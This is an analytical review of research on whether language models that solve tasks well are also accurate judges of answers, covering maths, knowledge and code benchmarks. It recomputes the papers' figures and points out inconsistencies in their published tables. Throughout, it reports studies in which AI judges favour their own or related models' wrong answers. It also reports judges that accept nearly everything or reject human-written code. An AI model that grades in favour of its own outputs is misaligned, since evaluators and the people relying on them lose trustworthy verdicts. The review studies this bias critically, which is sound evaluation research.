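GPT-4o is probably the strongest of the seven answering models, so a judge that always chooses its own answer should do worst against it. On MBPP+, Qwen2.5-72B has the highest average judging accuracy of the eleven judges, but its accuracy against GPT-4o is only 42.1%, the second-lowest. Gemma-2-9B ranks seventh on average but has the highest accuracy against GPT-4o, 74.4%. When only GPT-4o's answer was right, Qwen still chose its own answer 57.9% of the time, and Gemma did so 22.4% of the time.

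Across all eleven judges, the correlation between judging accuracy against GPT-4o and judging accuracy against the other six models is 0.39 on MATH500, 0.14 on MMLU and 0.15 on MBPP+ (calculated for this report from the published tables). With eleven judges, none of these correlations is distinguishable from zero. If judging accuracy measured one general skill, judges that are more accurate against the other six models should also tend to be more accurate against GPT-4o.

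This does not show that solving and judging are unrelated, because the comparison with GPT-4o has the opposite distortion. A weak solver is usually the one that is wrong, so it can score well by always choosing the other model's answer, and this strategy becomes less effective as the judge gets better at solving. Comparisons with weak models therefore raise the correlation, while comparisons with strong models lower it. Most of the seven are weak compared with the larger judges, so the net effect on the published correlations is probably upward. The effect may be large, but correcting the published tables for it would require each model's task accuracy and the number of discordant pairs.

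### Order, ties and tables that don't agree

The scoring rule creates a second problem, because a judge that contradicts itself when the order changes gets no credit.

Two judges that can each identify the correct answer in 60% of discordant pairs can still get different scores under this formula. If one picks at random in the remaining pairs but keeps the same answer in both orders, it gets half of them right and scores 80%. If the other always picks the first answer in those pairs, it gets no credit for them and scores 60%. If better solvers are also less affected by order, some of the correlation between solving and judging will come from that.

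The published scores may not follow the formula, however. Qwen2.5-3B chose itself over Mistral-7B on 1.6% of the MATH500 questions, or 8 of 500. It also reportedly chose itself in 71.4% of the cases where only Mistral was right, which must mean 5 of 7 because it chose itself only 8 times in total. It therefore correctly chose itself at most 3 times and Mistral at most twice, for at most 5 correct verdicts. But its judging accuracy is given as 48.8%, and it would need at least 20 correct verdicts to get a score that rounds to that.

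One possible explanation is that the accuracy tables score the two orders separately, so a judge that contradicts itself gets half a point. That would explain why the weakest judges, which almost never choose themselves consistently, score close to 50% rather than zero. Under that rule, the two invented judges would both score 80%, and order bias would not lower scores on average. Someone would have to check this guess against the code that Chen and colleagues released.

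The results for Phi-3.5 contain a simpler contradiction. In one table, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer in 100% of the MATH500 cases where only Phi was right. In another, 100% of its choices of its own answer on discordant pairs were correct. Both can't be true, because every choice of the first kind was wrong. A revised version of the paper from October 2025 has the same results. The figures for Mistral-7B are consistent with each other, which makes that pairing a safer example, but small differences between judges in these tables are weak evidence.

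### Choosing a wrong answer because it is one's own

Chen and colleagues call a judge's preference for its own answer legitimate when that answer is correct and harmful when only the other answer is correct. Models that were more accurate at the task chose their own answers more often overall, with correlations of 0.801 on MATH500, 0.817 on MMLU and 0.771 on MBPP+. For the strongest judges, most of these choices were legitimate. When exactly one of the two answers was correct and Qwen2.5-72B chose its own, that choice was right 97.3% of the time on MATH500, 84.1% on MMLU and 85.1% on MBPP+.

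These percentages have the same weakness as judging accuracy. If a judge always chooses its own answer, its share of legitimate choices equals the share of discordant pairs in which that answer is correct. A high percentage therefore shows that the model is a good solver, but not that it chose its answer because it could tell the answer was right.

The rate of harmful self-preference is more informative, because it covers only the cases where the judge was wrong:

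harmful rate = (times the judge chose its own wrong answer) / (discordant pairs on which only the other model was right)

On MATH500 and MMLU, models with higher task accuracy tend to choose their own answer more often when it is wrong. Qwen2.5-72B does so in 86% of such cases on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU. On MBPP+, the link between accuracy and this rate is weak. A judge that always chooses its own answer has a rate of 100% regardless of its accuracy. More accurate models give fewer wrong answers, so the total number of these judging errors can fall even as the rate rises.

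The 86% is an unweighted average of seven percentages. Five of them are 100%, and at least one of those seems to rest on only about three questions. The rate against GPT-4o is 53.3%, which requires at least 15 cases. Pooling all the cases would give the GPT-4o pairing more weight and probably lower the overall figure considerably.

The rate also varies greatly by model family. On MATH500, all four Llama models, including the two largest, have rates between 29% and 40%, while the far smaller Qwen2.5-3B has a rate of 57.5%. Much of the upward trend on maths comes from the two largest Qwen models, so it may reflect how one company trains its models more than how strong solvers behave in general.

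### Is it really self-preference?

A strong model's remaining mistakes tend to be on hard questions, where it might prefer a wrong answer no matter who wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by rerunning the experiment on the same three benchmarks with the same eleven judges. They took the questions that a judge had got wrong and another model had got right, and measured how likely the judge was to vote for its own wrong answer. Then they replaced that answer with a third model's wrong answer to the same question and measured again. The difference between the two measurements is the part of the judge's preference that depends on the answer being its own.

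The table shows the results for the largest judge in each family. The figures are average probabilities in percent, and the middle column is calculated from the other two.

| Benchmark and judge | Votes for its own wrong answer | Votes for another model's wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B | 54.1 | 34.1 | 20.0 |
| MATH500, Llama-3.3-70B | 21.4 | 25.2 | −3.8 |
| MATH500, Gemma-2-27B | 42.7 | 41.3 | 1.4 |
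| MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0 | 42.7 | 19.3 |
| MMLU, Llama-3.3-70B | 65.4 | 42.1 | 23.3 |
| MMLU, Gemma-2-27B | 43.2 | 42.3 | 0.9 |
| MBPP+, Qwen2.5-72B | 25.8 | 15.5 | 10.3 |
| MBPP+, Llama-3.3-70B | 38.7 | 29.7 | 9.0 |
| MBPP+, Gemma-2-27B | 41.0 | 32.6 | 8.4 |

Most of the apparent self-preference is ordinary judging error. On MATH500, the difference is zero or negative for seven of the eleven judges in the published table (the paper's text gives five). It is statistically significant for only two judges on MATH500, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, compared with seven on MMLU and seven on MBPP+.

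Roytburg and colleagues report that the control removes an average of 98.76% of self-preference on MATH500, which they call a near-total collapse. That average is misleading because a judge that favors its own wrong answers less than other models' counts as a reduction of more than 100%. Several such judges offset Qwen2.5-72B, which keeps more than a third of its original self-preference. The difference for Qwen2.5-72B is based on only 20 examples but is still significant.

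Part of Chen and colleagues' trend also remains after the control. On MMLU, the difference grows with model size in all three families, from 2.8 to 19.3 points in Qwen2.5, from −12.6 to 23.3 in Llama 3 and from −5.9 to 0.9 in Gemma-2. Stronger models seem somewhat more likely to favor their own wrong answers on knowledge questions.

The third model's wrong answer might be more obviously wrong than the judge's, which would exaggerate the difference. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only replacements that reached the same wrong answer as the judge, and got similar results with larger margins of error. A judge could still prefer its own version because it recognizes the style, or because it finds the reasoning convincing for the same reasons it made the mistake.

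Mahbub and Feng, in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, disguised who had written an answer. Replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference, as one would expect if judges recognize their own wording. But paraphrasing the answers to remove all stylistic cues could reverse this reduction, so recognition of style probably isn't the whole explanation for self-preference.

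### What the experiment supports

Chen and colleagues conclude that models that are good at solving tasks are generally accurate judges, and that this partly justifies relying on the strongest models for evaluation. They recommend testing how well a model solves tasks in a field before using it as a judge in that field, and having human reviewers handle the questions it is likely to get wrong. They hope that results from benchmarks with known answers can justify trusting strong models on harder tasks, where checking the judge takes a lot of work.

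The experiment supports the narrower claim that when a model has to decide between its own answer and another model's, a strong solver usually ends up with the correct one. This is relevant to systems in which a model can keep its answer or adopt another's, and to leaderboards on which the judge is also a contestant. On those leaderboards, the judge's remaining errors will tend to be in its own favour.

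Most judges, though, grade answers that other models wrote. A strong solver then can't score well by choosing its own answer, and has to tell right answers from wrong ones. We can't tell from Chen and colleagues' results how much of the correlation would remain in that setting. The revised version of their paper acknowledges the difference in design and cites two earlier studies that had models assess a fixed set of answers and also found a strong correlation.

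## Experiments in which many models check answers they did not write

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a strong solver could score well as a judge by always choosing its own answer. That strategy is impossible in JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues' benchmark, because GPT-4o wrote both answers in every pair. Every other judge has to work out which of two answers it didn't write is right.

### The same answers for every judge

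JudgeBench has 350 discordant pairs: 154 on knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro, 98 on reasoning puzzles and 56 on competition maths problems from LiveBench, and 42 on programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Tan and colleagues did not mix answers from several models, because a weak model's mistakes might be too easy to spot and a judge could rely on differences in style.

Four models then solved the questions that they judged. An earlier table gives their scores on maths and code. These are their percentages for the other two subjects and for all 350 questions.

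| Model | Knowledge, solving | Knowledge, judging | Reasoning, solving | Reasoning, judging | All, solving | All, judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61.0 | 62.3 | 62.2 | 66.3 | 64.6 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 48.1 | 55.8 | 63.3 | 54.1 | 57.7 | 56.9 |
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 50.6 | 53.1 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 56.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 | 49.4 | 42.9 | 42.9 | 40.3 | 47.1 |

(Llama's solving score for reasoning is the 63.3 that Tan and colleagues print under maths. Swapping the two scores reproduces Llama's total of 202 out of 350.)

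Across all 350 questions, the four models rank in the same order as solvers and as judges, and the correlation between solving and judging accuracy is 0.99 (own arithmetic). With only four models, the 95% interval runs from 0.47 to above 0.99. Only one right verdict separates Llama and GPT-4o as judges (199 against 198). The correlation is lower within each subject, ranging from 0.87 for knowledge to 0.53 for maths. Some of that drop is chance, since each subject has fewer questions. But there is also a real difference between subjects, as the models are better at judging maths and worse at judging code, which partly cancels out in the totals.

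GPT-4o's task accuracy on JudgeBench is a poor measure of its general ability, because the benchmark contains only questions that GPT-4o answers inconsistently. To see how much this matters, Tan and colleagues built a second set of 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Claude, the best solver of the five judges, ranked first on GPT-4o's pairs with 64.3% but third on its own with 44.8%. The other four judges scored between 1 and 7 points lower on Claude's pairs than on GPT-4o's. Claude wrote both answers in each of its pairs, so it can't have favoured its own answers over another model's. Its drop fits the premise behind JudgeBench, that a model judges poorly on questions it answers inconsistently.

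Tan and colleagues also tested newer models as judges, but did not test them as solvers. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before it replies, judged 70.6% of GPT-4o's pairs correctly at its lowest reasoning setting and 80.9% at its highest. At the highest setting, it judged all 42 code pairs correctly. No model can solve more than 100% of code problems, so the four older models' gap between solving and judging code is not inherent to the task.

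### A model's own answers, its family's and everyone else's

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, varied which model wrote the answers. They tested 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For the correlation between solving and judging, they used the 21 that had gone through post-training, the stage after basic training that teaches a model to follow instructions or to reason. Each of the 21 judged answers by all 21, for 441 pairings. In 21 pairings a model judged its own answers, in 96 it judged those of another model in its family, and in 324 it judged those of a model from a different family (own arithmetic).

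The judge sees a question and one answer, reasons in writing, and then labels the answer correct or incorrect. It gets no reference answer. The nine benchmarks contain no code:

- Maths: GSM8K and AIME, a US competition for school students.
- Knowledge and common sense: the science and social science parts of MMLU, graduate-level science questions from GPQA, and everyday questions from CSQA.
- Generated puzzles: Sudoku, multiplying two 4×4 matrices, and 3SAT, where the solver has to find true/false values that satisfy a list of conditions.

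Lu and colleagues average each judge's results over all nine and plot the averages against the judge's own task accuracy. The table shows the direction of each trend as task accuracy rises.

| Measure | Own answers | Same family | Other families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging accuracy | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| False positive rate | Rises | Rises | Falls slightly |

In the first column, judging accuracy would rise with task accuracy even if the judges never read anything. If every model labelled all of its own answers correct, each label would be right whenever the answer was, so judging accuracy would equal task accuracy and r would be 1. This is the pointwise version of a judge that always chooses its own answer in a pairwise comparison.

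Accepting every answer would not give better solvers an advantage in the last column. A judge that accepted every answer from other families would score those families' average task accuracy, which tends to be lower for a judge from a strong family because its own family's good answers are left out. Better solvers still judge more accurately there, and they accept slightly fewer wrong answers. This is better evidence that solving ability helps a model judge other models' work than Chen and colleagues' correlations are.

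The trend may still reflect general strength, since Lu and colleagues average task accuracy over maths, knowledge and puzzles. The 21 models are also less varied than the four family names suggest. Seven are Qwen2.5 models, six are Qwen3 models, and the four DeepSeek models are Qwen models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Only the four Llama models have a different origin. Some models paired across families are therefore fairly closely related, which may make the contrast with same-family judging look smaller than it is.

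The rising false positive rate for a model's own answers resembles the harmful self-preference that Chen and colleagues measured. Both could also arise because a strong solver's remaining mistakes are on hard questions. The same-family result is harder to explain this way. Larger judges in the DeepSeek family accepted more wrong answers from other models in the family, even though those models were mostly smaller and their mistakes should have been easier to spot. Lu and colleagues also found that judges accept more wrong answers from models whose solutions resemble their own.

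They also compared Qwen models before and after post-training, which controls for most differences between model families. Post-training raised average task accuracy by 8.2% in Qwen2.5 and 35.4% in Qwen3. In both families, it also made the models accept more of their own wrong answers but judge other families' answers better.

### When the more accurate judge is less useful

A judge's accuracy and its false positive rate can both rise when it accepts more of a strong model's answers. Most of those answers are right, so the extra answers it accepts include more right ones than wrong ones.

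Lu and colleagues therefore propose another measure, verifier gain. They have in mind a system that keeps asking a model for new answers until the judge accepts one. The gain is the improvement that the judge brings:

gain = precision − task accuracy of the answering model

Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right. If the answering model is right with probability a, and the judge accepts a share T of right answers and a share F of wrong ones, then

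precision = aT / [aT + (1 − a)F]

Suppose the answering model is right 90% of the time and two judges each assess 1,000 of its answers (own arithmetic).

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 900 | 855 (95%) | 765 (85%) |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 100 | 90 (90%) | 20 (20%) |
| Judging accuracy | 86.5% | 84.5% |
| Precision | 90.5% | 97.5% |
| Verifier gain | 0.5 points | 7.5 points |

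The lenient judge is more accurate but almost useless as a filter, because it accepts nearly every answer. A judge that accepted all 1,000 answers would have higher accuracy than either judge, at 90%, but a gain of zero.

Verifier gain is the wrong measure for some other uses, though. If the judges are used to estimate the answering model's accuracy, which is 90%, the lenient judge's estimate of 94.5% is closer than the strict judge's 78.5%. Gain also doesn't account for how many right answers a judge rejects. A judge that accepts 1% of right answers and no wrong ones has perfect precision and the highest possible gain, but the system would need about 111 attempts for each answer it accepts.

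Lu and colleagues find that gains are smallest when models check their own answers and largest across families. Better solvers get no larger gains from checking themselves. Part of this is arithmetic, because the gain can never exceed the answering model's error rate. Take a judge that always accepts 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones:

| Task accuracy of the answering model | Largest possible gain | Gain from this judge |
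|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 points | 6.6 points |
| 60% | 40 points | 22.6 points |
| 30% | 70 points | 27.6 points |

A strong model's own answers leave little room for improvement, while many of the answers it checks from other families come from weaker models. It would therefore show a larger gain when checking other families, even if it treated all answers alike. The false positive rates aren't limited in this way, so they are better evidence that judges treat related models' answers differently.

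Another reason strong models gain little from checking their own answers, Lu and colleagues suggest, is that they already check their work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

To test whether verifier gain predicts real improvements, Lu and colleagues ran the resampling system on 144 pairings of small models, with up to ten attempts per question. Predicted and actual gains correlated, more strongly with ten attempts than with three, but a correlation doesn't show that the predicted gains are the right size. The formula pools all the questions, while a real system has to find an answer to each one separately. If a model always solves one question and never solves another, and the judge accepts every right answer and 20% of wrong ones, the formula gives a precision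 of 83% and a gain of 33 points. The real gain is zero, because resampling the second question only produces more wrong answers.

The kind of task also matters. Lu and colleagues plot one point per benchmark instead of one per judge, and find that benchmarks that are easy to solve are also easy to judge. But judging is easier relative to solving on Sudoku, 3SAT and the two maths benchmarks than on matrix multiplication and the knowledge and common-sense questions. A judge can quickly check a finished Sudoku by looking at each row, column and box, but to check a factual answer it needs much the same knowledge as the answering model. The maths result agrees with JudgeBench, where judges did better than solvers on maths. This gives some reason to expect that a judge's ability to solve the task matters more for factual answers than for maths.

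### Good solvers that grade badly

The main evidence against a close link comes from the benchmark *MR-GSM8K* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2023). MetaMath-7B, a small model trained for maths, wrote the benchmark's 2,999 solutions to GSM8K problems and variants of them. Human annotators marked 1,428 as correct and 1,571 as incorrect. Fourteen models then had to say whether each solution was correct and, if it wasn't, find the first wrong step and explain the mistake.

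DeepSeek-v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet solved GSM8K problems about as well as GPT-4, but scored more than 20 points lower on MR-Score, the benchmark's overall measure. Zeng and colleagues take gaps like this as a sign that current training produces models that imitate correct solutions without understanding the rules behind them.

MR-Score combines the three tasks, and its published values imply weights of 0.2 for the verdict, 0.3 for finding the first wrong step and 0.5 for explaining it (own arithmetic). The table shows the verdict separately because it is what most judges have to give, yet it has the smallest weight. The fourth column is the average of the second and third, so a judge that guesses gets 50%.

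| Judge | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions rejected | Average | MR-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 69.5% | 91.8% | 80.7% | 50.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.6% | 83.0% | 75.3% | 38.3 |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 60.1% | 87.2% | 73.7% | 29.8 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 83.7% | 57.1% | 70.4% | 20.9 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL | 77.3% | 52.3% | 64.8% | 11.6 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 35.1% | 89.8% | 62.5% | 23.5 |
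| Phi-3 (3.8B) | 11.3% | 98.5% | 54.9% | 22.9 |
| WizardMath-7B | 99.3% | 0.5% | 49.9% | 0.2 |
| MetaMath-70B | 7.8% | 0.3% | 4.1% | 0.0 |

GPT-4-Turbo's lead over DeepSeek-v2 shrinks from almost 21 points on MR-Score to 7 when models are scored only on their verdicts. GPT-4-Turbo's lead over Claude 3 Sonnet is still 18 points, mainly because Claude rejected almost two thirds of the correct solutions. This may reflect strictness more than an inability to judge. When Zeng and colleagues added three graded solutions to the instructions as examples, two of them correct, Claude accepted 88.4% of correct solutions but rejected only 44.8% of wrong ones.

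MR-Score also favours judges that reject many solutions, since two of its three parts use only the wrong solutions. Phi-3 rejects nearly every solution and its verdicts are barely better than guessing, yet it scores slightly higher than Qwen1.5-72B, which judges correctness far better. Zeng and colleagues cite this result as evidence that a small model can match one about twenty times its size.

Solving accuracy might predict judging accuracy so weakly here for two more reasons. First, leading models had already passed 80% on GSM8K, which leaves a narrow range of scores and weakens any correlation. Second, the annotators marked a solution as incorrect if it reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. A judge that solves the problem and compares final answers would accept such a solution, so solving ability helps less than it would on most benchmarks.

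The models trained specifically for maths are stronger evidence. MetaMath-70B rarely gave a usable verdict, and WizardMath-7B accepted almost everything. Zeng and colleagues found that such models tended to go back to solving the problem when asked to grade a solution. Because they weren't following the instructions, their poor verdicts don't show that they couldn't recognise a mistake. But the effect is the same for someone choosing a judge, who could not have learned of the problem from a maths leaderboard. DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, also a maths model, did follow the instructions and gave better verdicts than Claude 3 Sonnet.

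Among general models, newer and stronger ones do much better. The later conference version, Zeng's *MR-GSM8K* (2025), reports that OpenAI's o1 models beat the other leading models by more than 20 points. In *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-32B has an MR-Score of 55.6 and Mistral-7B has 4.0, and larger models consistently do better.

Finding the wrong step may nonetheless be a partly separate skill. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, tested this on two sets of worked solutions. They found that models good at word problems struggle to find the wrong step even when they can see a correct solution, so the difficulty can't be due only to not knowing the answer. High task accuracy is therefore a poor reason to trust a model's account of where a solution went wrong, even if the model judges correctly whether the solution is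 right.

### How small a judge can be

*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 small models as judges, with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, on eight benchmarks of maths, science and general reasoning. The judges checked answers written by Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-8B. Every judge saw the correct answer as a reference, so the experiment tests how well models compare answers more than how well they work them out.

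Each judge gave its verdict either in one word or after written reasoning. The table shows the judging accuracy of nine of them. A judge that accepted every answer would score about 68% (own calculation).

| Judge | Parameters | One-word verdict | Verdict after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 67.9% | 76.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 billion | 43.2% | 65.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 73.9% | 79.9% |
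| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 84.1% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 billion | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | 88.2% | 87.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 billion | 77.5% | 86.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 86.8% | 83.7% |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 89.6% | 87.2% |

Llama-3.1-8B served as both an answering model and a judge. It solved only 58% of the questions but gave the right one-word verdict on 87% of the answers. A model given the correct answer can judge much more accurately than it can answer the questions itself, as Chandak and colleagues also found on maths.

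Even the best judges scored only about 80% on HellaSwag, a set of sentence-completion questions that makes up almost a third of the data. Laddha and colleagues attribute this to the common sense that the questions demand. But the judges already had the correct option and only needed to compare it with the one the answering model chose. The strongest judges from two model families all scored between 79% and 80%, with or without reasoning. Such similar scores could also come from errors in the program that extracts the chosen option from each answer, in which case the best judges' overall scores understate their accuracy.

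Judging ability has no sharp size cutoff. Given a reference answer, the two smallest models do no better than accepting everything when they answer in one word, and reasoning raises only Qwen3-0.6B clearly above that baseline. Every judge in the table with at least 1.7 billion parameters beats the baseline, but Qwen3-1.7B does better than Llama-3.2-3B in both formats, so the model's family and generation matter as well as its size.

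Laddha and colleagues do conclude that a different task, scoring the quality of summaries and conversations from 1 to 5, requires a minimum capability that models as small as Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B lack. Those two models' scores had almost no correlation with scores from people or much larger models. On the conversations, however, Llama-3.1-8B had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the larger models, slightly below the 0.07 of Llama-3.2-1B. Phi-4, the best judge of correctness, reached 0.22, while a version of it trained to reason reached 0.57. How well a model judges right and wrong answers is therefore a weak guide to how well it will score answers that have no single correct version.

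## Experiments on judging code

Suppose a model is asked for a Python function that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list, and it writes one that sorts the list and returns the second item from the end. The function correctly returns 5 for the list 3, 7, 5, but for 7, 7, 5 it returns 7 when the answer is still 5. Because the code works on most lists, a judge will probably accept it unless it checks a list whose largest number appears more than once.

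A benchmark can catch a mistake in a function by running it on a set of tests. A judge usually can't run anything, so it has to predict from the text what the program will do on inputs the judge hasn't seen. If it could run good tests, its verdict would be unnecessary. *Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) points out that a tiny edit can make a correct program wrong, and that two correct programs may look nothing alike. *CodeJudge-Eval* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2024) counts a program as faulty if it takes more than two seconds on any test, so its judges also had to estimate running times.

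The tests can be wrong. In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025) checked the 460 problems of the CoderEval benchmark before using it. They dropped 86 of them because the benchmark's own solution failed the tests in 59 and an empty or dummy function passed in the other 27.

Judging scores also need to be compared with a baseline. In the simplest version of CodeJudge-Eval, twelve models labelled each of 1,860 programs as correct, failing to compile or having some other fault. GPT-4o was right on 84.3%, but a judge that always chose "other fault" would have scored 81.2%. DeepSeek Coder 6.7B, a small model built for code, scored 10.4%, close to the 9.6% it would have got by calling every program correct.

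### CodeJudgeBench

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CodeJudgeBench*, tested 26 judges on 5,352 discordant pairs, built from a pool of 1,055 programming-competition problems. There are three tasks:

- Code generation (2,103 pairs): the judge picks the program that solves the problem.
- Code repair (2,409 pairs): the judge also sees a faulty program with its error message, and picks the repair that works.
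- Test generation (840 pairs): the judge sees two tests, each an input with an expected output, and picks the one whose output is right.

Strong models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the answers. As in JudgeBench, the same model wrote both answers in each pair, so pairs exist only for problems that the model solved on some attempts and failed on others. Every judge saw each pair in both orders, and Jiang and colleagues averaged the two results, so guessing or always choosing the first answer scores 50%. They told general-purpose judges to write their own solution before comparing the answers.

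| Judge | Reasons at length | Code generation | Code repair | Test generation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 82.0 | 84.9 | 79.5 | 82.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Yes | 79.2 | 83.3 | 77.3 | 79.9 |
| Claude 4 Opus | Yes | 75.9 | 81.4 | 71.8 | 76.4 |
| QwQ-32B | Yes | 76.9 | 78.2 | 74.1 | 76.4 |
| AceReason-14B | Yes | 72.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 73.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 74.9 | 75.1 | 67.3 | 72.4 |
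| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 72.4 | 73.6 | 67.5 | 71.2 |
| DeepCoder-14B | Yes | 65.9 | 68.5 | 63.5 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 71.2 | 71.5 | 54.1 | 65.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Yes | 64.2 | 69.0 | 61.0 | 64.7 |
| RM-R1-14B | Yes | 65.5 | 67.8 | 56.0 | 63.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 58.3 | 65.9 | 53.2 | 59.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | No | 58.9 | 61.3 | 51.5 | 57.2 |
| Self-Taught-70B | No | 57.4 | 59.9 | 51.7 | 56.4 |

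The 17 judges that reason at length all score higher than the other nine, averaging between 62.6% and 82.1% compared with 52.9% to 59.1%. Size matters far less. Qwen3-8B beats Self-Taught-70B, a model nearly nine times its size that Meta trained as a judge. Larger models do better within the Qwen3 family, but going from 14 to 32 billion parameters adds only about one point. Claude 4 Opus scores lower than Claude 4 Sonnet.

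Jiang and colleagues write, citing earlier work, that strong coders aren't necessarily strong judges. They give no coding scores for their 26 judges, so their data can't show whether models rank similarly at coding and judging. However, they describe reasoning models as the best at writing code, and these models are also the best judges, which suggests a broad link between the two abilities.

Three of the models are further-trained versions of a fourth, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. DeepCoder was trained further on writing code, and Jiang and colleagues say it performs about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini on LiveCodeBench, the benchmark from which they took their problems. Yet it judges only 1.3 points better than R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a difference that could be chance. AceReason, which was trained further on maths and then code, judges 9.2 points better than the original model, while RM-R1, which was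 trained further on judging, does 1.6 points worse. Extra training in coding can therefore come with much better judging or hardly any improvement.

Judges' accuracy depends heavily on which model wrote the programs. On code generation, twelve judges averaged 79.5% on pairs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 62.1% on pairs by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and QwQ-32B both scored 61.3% on Gemini's pairs, but on Claude's pairs QwQ scored 88.2% and Claude 73.4%. Claude's low score on its own pairs fits the idea that models judge poorly on problems they solve inconsistently. But that can't fully explain the score, because RM-R1-32B scored about as low on those pairs and wrote none of them.

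Jiang and colleagues also divide the pairs into easy, medium and hard, based on how many of the top judges got each pair right. Most judges score below 50% on the hard code-generation pairs, partly because pairs were labelled hard when good judges failed on them. AceCodeRM-7B, one of the weakest judges overall, beats QwQ-32B on these pairs (50.7% to 49.3%), probably because the labels don't depend on its errors.

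Pointwise judging, in which judges scored each program separately from 1 to 5, did worse than pairwise judging. About half of the pairs ended in a tie. QwQ-32B scored the right program higher in 46.1% of pairs, scored the wrong one higher in 7.3%, and tied on the rest. Jiang and colleagues conclude that pairwise judging suits code better. Counting each tie as half a point would give QwQ-32B 69.4%, against 76.9% in pairwise judging, which reduces the pairwise lead from 30.8 points to 7.5 (own arithmetic). The ties matter to anyone who wants to know whether a single program works, because a judge that can pick the better of two programs may still be unable to tell that the other one is broken.

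### Single functions in Java and Python

Crupi and colleagues tested the pointwise case, in which the judge sees a description and one function and decides whether the function is correct. Eight models wrote functions for the 374 CoderEval problems that remained after the checks. Each model then judged all the models' functions, including its own, and the human-written solutions, a total of 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions.

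GPT-4-turbo was the best judge. The table shows its error rates with the best prompt, which asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the smallest model's error rates for comparison. The last column (own arithmetic) averages accuracy on right and wrong code, so guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | Wrong code accepted | Right code rejected | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo, Java | 50% | 28% | 61% |
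| GPT-4-turbo, Python | 35% | 54% | 55.5% |
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B, Java | 79% | 18% | 51.5% |

Even the best judge did poorly. Missing context doesn't seem to explain this, because the findings were the same for functions that need no outside code. All eight models are now old, and none reasons at length by default.

For Java, another of Crupi and colleagues' tables can be used to check roughly whether the best writers of code were also the best judges. It lists the share of each writer's functions that a judge accepted, minus the share that passed the tests. DeepSeek Coder 1.3B accepted about 80% of functions whether they were right or wrong, so subtracting its figures from 80% gives an approximate pass rate for each writer (own arithmetic). The last column is Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the tests and corrects for chance much as Scott's π does.

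| Model | Estimated pass rate as writer | Kappa as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 39% | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 37% | 0.15 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 37% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 33% | 0.21 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 31% | 0.10 |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 23% | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 22% | 0.03 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 20% | 0.04 |

The three models that are worst at writing code are also the three worst judges, but the best judge ranks only fourth at writing code. The rank correlation between the two skills is about 0.7. I would not put much weight on it, because there are eight models and each pass rate could be several points off.

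The judges were much harsher on human-written code than on model-written code. GPT-4-turbo rejected 47% of the human-written Java methods and GPT-3.5-turbo rejected 72%, although all of them pass their tests. Crupi and colleagues suggest that human code looks less natural to a language model. Only GPT-4-turbo showed any preference for its own code, and the effect was tiny.

To test whether correct verdicts came from understanding the code, Crupi and colleagues took 332 functions that both GPT-4-turbo and GPT-3.5-turbo had correctly accepted. They made two versions of each, one with an inserted bug and one with slightly different code that behaved identically. Both models rejected at least 88% of the buggy versions. But GPT-4-turbo also rejected 21% of the harmless Java rewrites and 36% of the Python ones, and GPT-3.5-turbo rejected about half. Some of the correct rejections may therefore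 be due more to a general tendency to reject altered code than to recognizing the bug. Inserted bugs also seem easier to spot than the mistakes models make when they write code themselves. GPT-4-turbo missed half of those mistakes in Java.

### How one sentence in the prompt changes the verdict

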